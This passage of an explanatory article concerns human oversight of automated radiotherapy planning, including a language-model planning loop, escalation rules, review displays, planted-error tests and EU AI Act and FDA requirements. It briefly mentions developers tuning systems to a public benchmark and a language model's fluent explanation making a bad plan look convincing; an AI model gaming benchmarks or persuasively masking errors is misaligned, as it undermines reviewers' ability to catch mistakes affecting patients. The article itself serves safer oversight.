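A loop also needs a way to escalate, and the rule could be very simple. In the SAGE logs that Nusrat and Thind examined, no successful run needed more than four dose calculations. Escalating after a goal had failed five times in a row would therefore have caught all four failed runs without interrupting any of the 35 successful ones. But this rule is fitted to past data, and with only 35 successes, the true rate of needless escalation could be as high as 8%.

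Ordinary code should count the attempts and trigger the escalation, since SAGE's language model never saw the attempt number. Code can also check arithmetically for missing structures and contradictory goals, and in OpenGray such checks did better than the language models. But they cover only anticipated conflicts, and developers can tune a system to a public benchmark. Nusrat and Thind therefore want future versions of OpenGray to include types of conflict that developers haven't seen.

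The escalation message should include the failing goal, the best value reached and the number of attempts that produced a new dose. It should also include whether the software has proved the request impossible or simply hasn't found a plan, so the physician knows whether to change a goal or ask a human planner to try.

Some patients shouldn't enter the planning loop. According to McEntee, David Wiant, a physicist at Cone Health in North Carolina, told a 2023 conference that unexpected results from automated planning almost always come from something unusual about the patient, such as an implant or earlier radiotherapy. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) recommends that each department define a scope of use for contouring software, with exclusions that might include artificial hips or previous surgery. A planning loop could apply a similar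 list and escalate excluded cases before its first round.

### What the reviewer should see

When a report marks a goal as "met", it repeats something the loop has already checked. The distance from the limit is more informative, but it can direct attention to the wrong organ. These invented results for a prostate plan show how:

| Goal | Usual report | Limit | Calculated | Estimated to be achievable |
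|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate PTV D98 | Met | at least 57.0 Gy | 58.6 Gy | 58.8 Gy |
| Rectum V60 | Met | at most 3% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Bladder V48 | Met | at most 25% | 19% | 11% |

The last column shows that the bladder figure could fall by almost half, even though it is already well within its limit. A reviewer who looked only at the distance from each limit would worry about the rectum instead, where little improvement is possible. A knowledge-based model or a tool like Dose+ could supply the estimates in that column.

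Nobody has tested whether this display would change what physicians approve. There is some evidence that the estimates would be useful, since physicians agreed with most of the excess doses one model identified in head and neck plans. The display should include the typical error of each estimate, especially for organs that overlap the target. Physicians might rely too heavily on the estimates, as people do with other machine suggestions.

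The reviewer also needs to see the inputs. The screen could show the margin the user entered next to the directive's margin. Comparing two numbers should be easier than using the labels and reference outlines that didn't help in the test by Court and colleagues. This approach is untested for margins, though the residents' results with the rearranged RPA request form slightly support it.

An alternative plan would show the physician what else was possible. This is technically feasible, since the US-cleared planning module that Imaging Technology News describes already displays options side by side. But that feature is for planners, and the article reports no test of its effect on physicians' approvals. More choice also didn't reliably help in the pilot study where physicians explored trade-offs themselves.

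One alternative with a clearly different priority, such as less dose to the rectum and more to the bladder, would probably be more useful than ten similar plans. The alternative should meet the same hard goals. If it is obviously worse, it may only make the software's first choice look better.

The reviewer should also get a short record of why the loop stopped, which objectives it relaxed and how much the last rounds improved the plan. For the head and neck patient described by Yang and colleagues, the record could show that the software set a strict mandible objective and then relaxed it to protect the target. Code should generate the record from the log, because a language model's fluent explanation might make a bad choice more convincing, as the supporting passages seemed to do in the dermatology experiment. The effect of such a record on plan review is unknown.

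None of this will help much if approving a plan is far easier than returning it, as it is with the RPA. According to the developers' summary in the FDA document, users can't easily edit the RPA's VMAT plans. A clinic that rejects one has to delete it and make another in its own planning system. For simpler treatments, the RPA makes the plan before the user reviews the contours, so anyone who edits a contour in the RPA must also delete the plan.

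A button that returns a plan to the loop with a short written request, like the one in the SAGE study, might make physicians more willing to ask for changes. This is also a proposal, and a clinic would need to track both needless and useful requests.

### Checks that depend less on vigilance

After their margin test, Court and colleagues held a discussion among the study's participants about what might work better. They listed six remedies in rough order of likely effectiveness:

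1. Default margins set by each institution
2. Alerts when a user changes a default
3. A checklist of high-risk items
4. Automated verification
5. Training that gives users realistic expectations
6. Warnings in the user guide

The order reflects the participants' opinions, and the study did not test any of the six. The checklist study by Nealon and colleagues gives some support for putting the user guide last, since only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the residents had gone through all the training material.

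With a default, the clinic's standard margin is already on the form, and the user enters a number only for a patient who needs a different one. The RPA's form already restricts each number to a permitted range, but 3 mm was evidently within that range. The team is now adding default margins, along with an alert that appears when a user changes one and warns that margin errors are hard to catch later. The user is still filling in the form at that point and can correct a slip immediately. A wrong default would affect every patient until someone noticed, so a second person should check the value before the clinic starts using it.

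Automated verification may deserve a higher place, at least for anything a computer can work out exactly. Software can detect without clinical judgement that someone entered 66 Gy for a patient prescribed 60 Gy. It can also compare an entered margin with the directive. If only the outlines are available, it can expand the CTV by the correct margin and measure the gap between the result and the plan's PTV. Programs expand outlines slightly differently, so this check would need a tolerance of about a millimetre. It might then miss the wrong margin towards the rectum, but should still detect the larger error in the other directions.

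Such a check can only make sure that somebody confirms a departure from the directive. It can't detect whether the physician had a good reason for it. It also needs testing for false alarms. Elizabeth Covington, the quality and safety director quoted by McEntee, warns clinics not to release automatic checks too soon, because false positives desensitise staff to the flags.

Covington's department scores the risk of each tool before using it. The score combines how many patients the tool will affect, how much it will influence clinical decisions, and how hard it would be for an independent reviewer to find a mistake in the software. A margin check and a planning agent might affect the same number of patients, but a mistake in the margin check would be far easier to find.

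Reviewers can use a short checklist for questions that software can't settle. Nealon and colleagues started with 90 items, which 80% of the physicists considered too many. Much of the list repeated checks the physicists already made in any plan review. The researchers cut it to 18 items, keeping the basic planning parameters and every check aimed at the known failures of automated plans. Clinics are meant to use it alongside their normal review.

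The evidence for the long checklist may not apply to the short one, which the researchers tried only on residents, without a clear benefit. Participants said that using a checklist didn't make their reviews longer, though this was their own impression. For a planning loop, it would make sense to add questions about why the loop stopped and whether any organ dose could be lower, but nobody has tested those additions.

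### What the rates would mean for 1,000 plans

Suppose a clinic reviews 1,000 automated plans, of which 20 contain a serious error. The 2% error rate is invented, but the detection rates in this table come from the checklist studies:

| Reviewers | Detection rate | Errors found | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists, usual review | 68% | about 14 | about 6 |
| Physicists, 90-item checklist | 88% | about 18 | about 2 |
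| Residents, usual review | 53% | about 11 | about 9 |
| Residents, 18-item checklist | 70% | 14 | 6 |

If the whole improvement among physicists was due to the checklist, it would stop about four more errors per 1,000 plans. Whether that is worth the effort also depends on how many sound plans the reviewers question. A check with a specificity of 63%, that of the most discriminating physicist in the margin test, would wrongly flag about 363 of the 980 sound plans. Even if it caught all 20 errors, only about one flag in 19 would be right. If each false alarm took ten minutes to resolve, staff would spend about 60 hours on them. An automated check with a specificity of 99% would raise about ten false alarms.

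These figures can't describe a single real system, because the detection rates come from planted errors in cervical, chest wall, and head and neck plans, while the specificity comes from one physicist's judgement of prostate margins. The checklist may also have led reviewers to question more plans that were sound, but the published results don't include a false alarm rate for it.

Preventing errors before review could do as much as improving the review. If default values and automatic checks removed ten of the 20 errors, physicists reviewing in their usual way would miss about three of the remaining ten, provided that those were no harder to find. That is close to the result with the 90-item checklist, and it wouldn't require extra work from the reviewers.

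### Monitoring after the software is in use

Nealon and colleagues plan to test new RPA users on a set of plans, several of which contain known errors. Users who find every error may start using the system. If a user misses any, that user receives more training, and the developers add any missing items to the checklist.

Luck would strongly affect the result of such a short test. With five planted errors, a reviewer who normally catches 88% would miss at least one 47% of the time and be sent for more training, while one who normally catches 68% would find all five and pass 15% of the time. The test is still useful for teaching reviewers what the errors look like, but it's a poor measure of an individual's skill.

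Regularly planting errors across a whole department would show more clearly how often reviewers catch them. Suppose the clinic plants two errors a month and investigates if reviewers miss six or more of the year's 24. If the department's true detection rate is 88%, the clinic has about a 6% chance of investigating unnecessarily. If the rate has fallen to 68%, the clinic has about an 83% chance of noticing. These figures assume that the errors are equally hard to find and that each result is independent. A year is a long time to wait, so a large department might plant errors more often.

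The planted plans should belong to fictitious patients, and the software must prevent anyone from sending them to a treatment machine. Reviewers will learn that the tests exist, which may make them more careful, as it seemed to in the chart-round study. The clinic would then overestimate how well people review when they don't expect a test. But if the tests continue, the extra care may benefit real patients.

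The clinic should also track how much staff change the software's output. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests comparing each automatic contour with the version that staff approve, and its guidance lists planting deliberate errors as one way to test for bias. For dose plans, a clinic could record how often physicians return a plan and how much the dose changes afterwards. A fall in these figures would be as ambiguous as the decline in editing in Cyprus, but complacency would be a less likely explanation if staff still found as many planted errors as before.

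Finally, the clinic should decide in advance what would make it suspend automated planning. Possible triggers include too many missed errors, a serious fault that reaches a patient, or a sudden rise in escalations. A software update should also prompt a pause for retesting. For contouring software, the college recommends testing at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol before first use. A clinic could repeat a test of that size after an update, though 20 cases may reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. Any clinic that adopts these proposed triggers will need enough trained planners to work without the software.

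### What regulators and professional bodies require

US clearances leave the final decision to people. The FDA document for the RPA requires users to review its contours and plans in their own planning system. According to Innolitics (2025), which republishes FDA records, RayStation "proposes" plans that authorised users must review and approve before treatment. Another Innolitics record requires qualified medical practitioners to approve plans made with Accuray's system. Radformation's software is intended to "assist" planning professionals, according to Innolitics' *EZFluence (RADEZ V2) (K261718)* (2026). The FDA clearance for Dose+ goes further and excludes treatment decisions from the software's intended use. These terms make human review compulsory but don't set a detection rate that reviewers must achieve.

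*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. If a planning system showed only the goals a plan met, its output would arguably be hard to interpret correctly, though it isn't yet clear how regulators will apply the rule.

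The article won't apply to AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028, the date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI-enabled medical devices fall under the high-risk rules. The rules cover devices that need an outside conformity assessment, as planning software normally does.

A system already on the market before that date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could affect public hospitals that count as public authorities. The regulation also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

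The technical details are also unfinished. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard, on quality management. A developer designing a plan-review screen now has a legal principle to follow but few agreed specifications.

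Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists makes the professional who approves an automatic contour "ultimately responsible" for its clinical use. It also calls for dedicated review time in clinicians' job plans and for training, because reviewing a contour is a different skill from drawing one. Reviewers should work systematically, starting with the targets and the organs close to them, which matter most for the dose.

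This guidance covers contours and doesn't set rules for approving dose plans, but its advice on time and training would suit both tasks. In the US, the physics guideline by Xia and colleagues already makes the oncologist ultimately responsible for the quality of an accepted plan, whoever or whatever made it.

### Can a named approver become a scapegoat?

A critic could object that naming a human approver under these rules shifts the blame without making treatment safer. After an accident, the manufacturer could cite its instructions for human review and the hospital could cite the physician's signature, even though the physician may have had only a few minutes and a report in which every goal had passed. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, says that "too many people perceive human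 oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI because somebody is checking it.

The objection is right that a signature doesn't make anyone better at finding errors. Telling people about automation bias may not be enough either. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice contained errors. A provider that met the requirement on automation bias with only an on-screen warning would probably achieve little.

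Human review is still useful. In the 1,000-plan example, physicists reviewing in their usual way would stop about 14 of the 20 errors, all of which would pass without review. Article 14 also addresses part of the objection by making the provider responsible for a design that people can oversee. But it doesn't specify who is liable when a reviewer misses something, so a physician could still be blamed for a poor design.

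Planted errors could help a clinic assign responsibility more fairly, because they show what a competent reviewer can be expected to find under normal conditions. A physician who ignores a clearly displayed prescription error that nearly all colleagues catch has probably been careless. But it would be unfair to blame the next physician who misses the 3 mm margin, because only one of the five physicists in that test gave good evidence of being able to tell a wrong margin from a right one. Blame also wouldn't stop the form from accepting 3 mm for the next patient.
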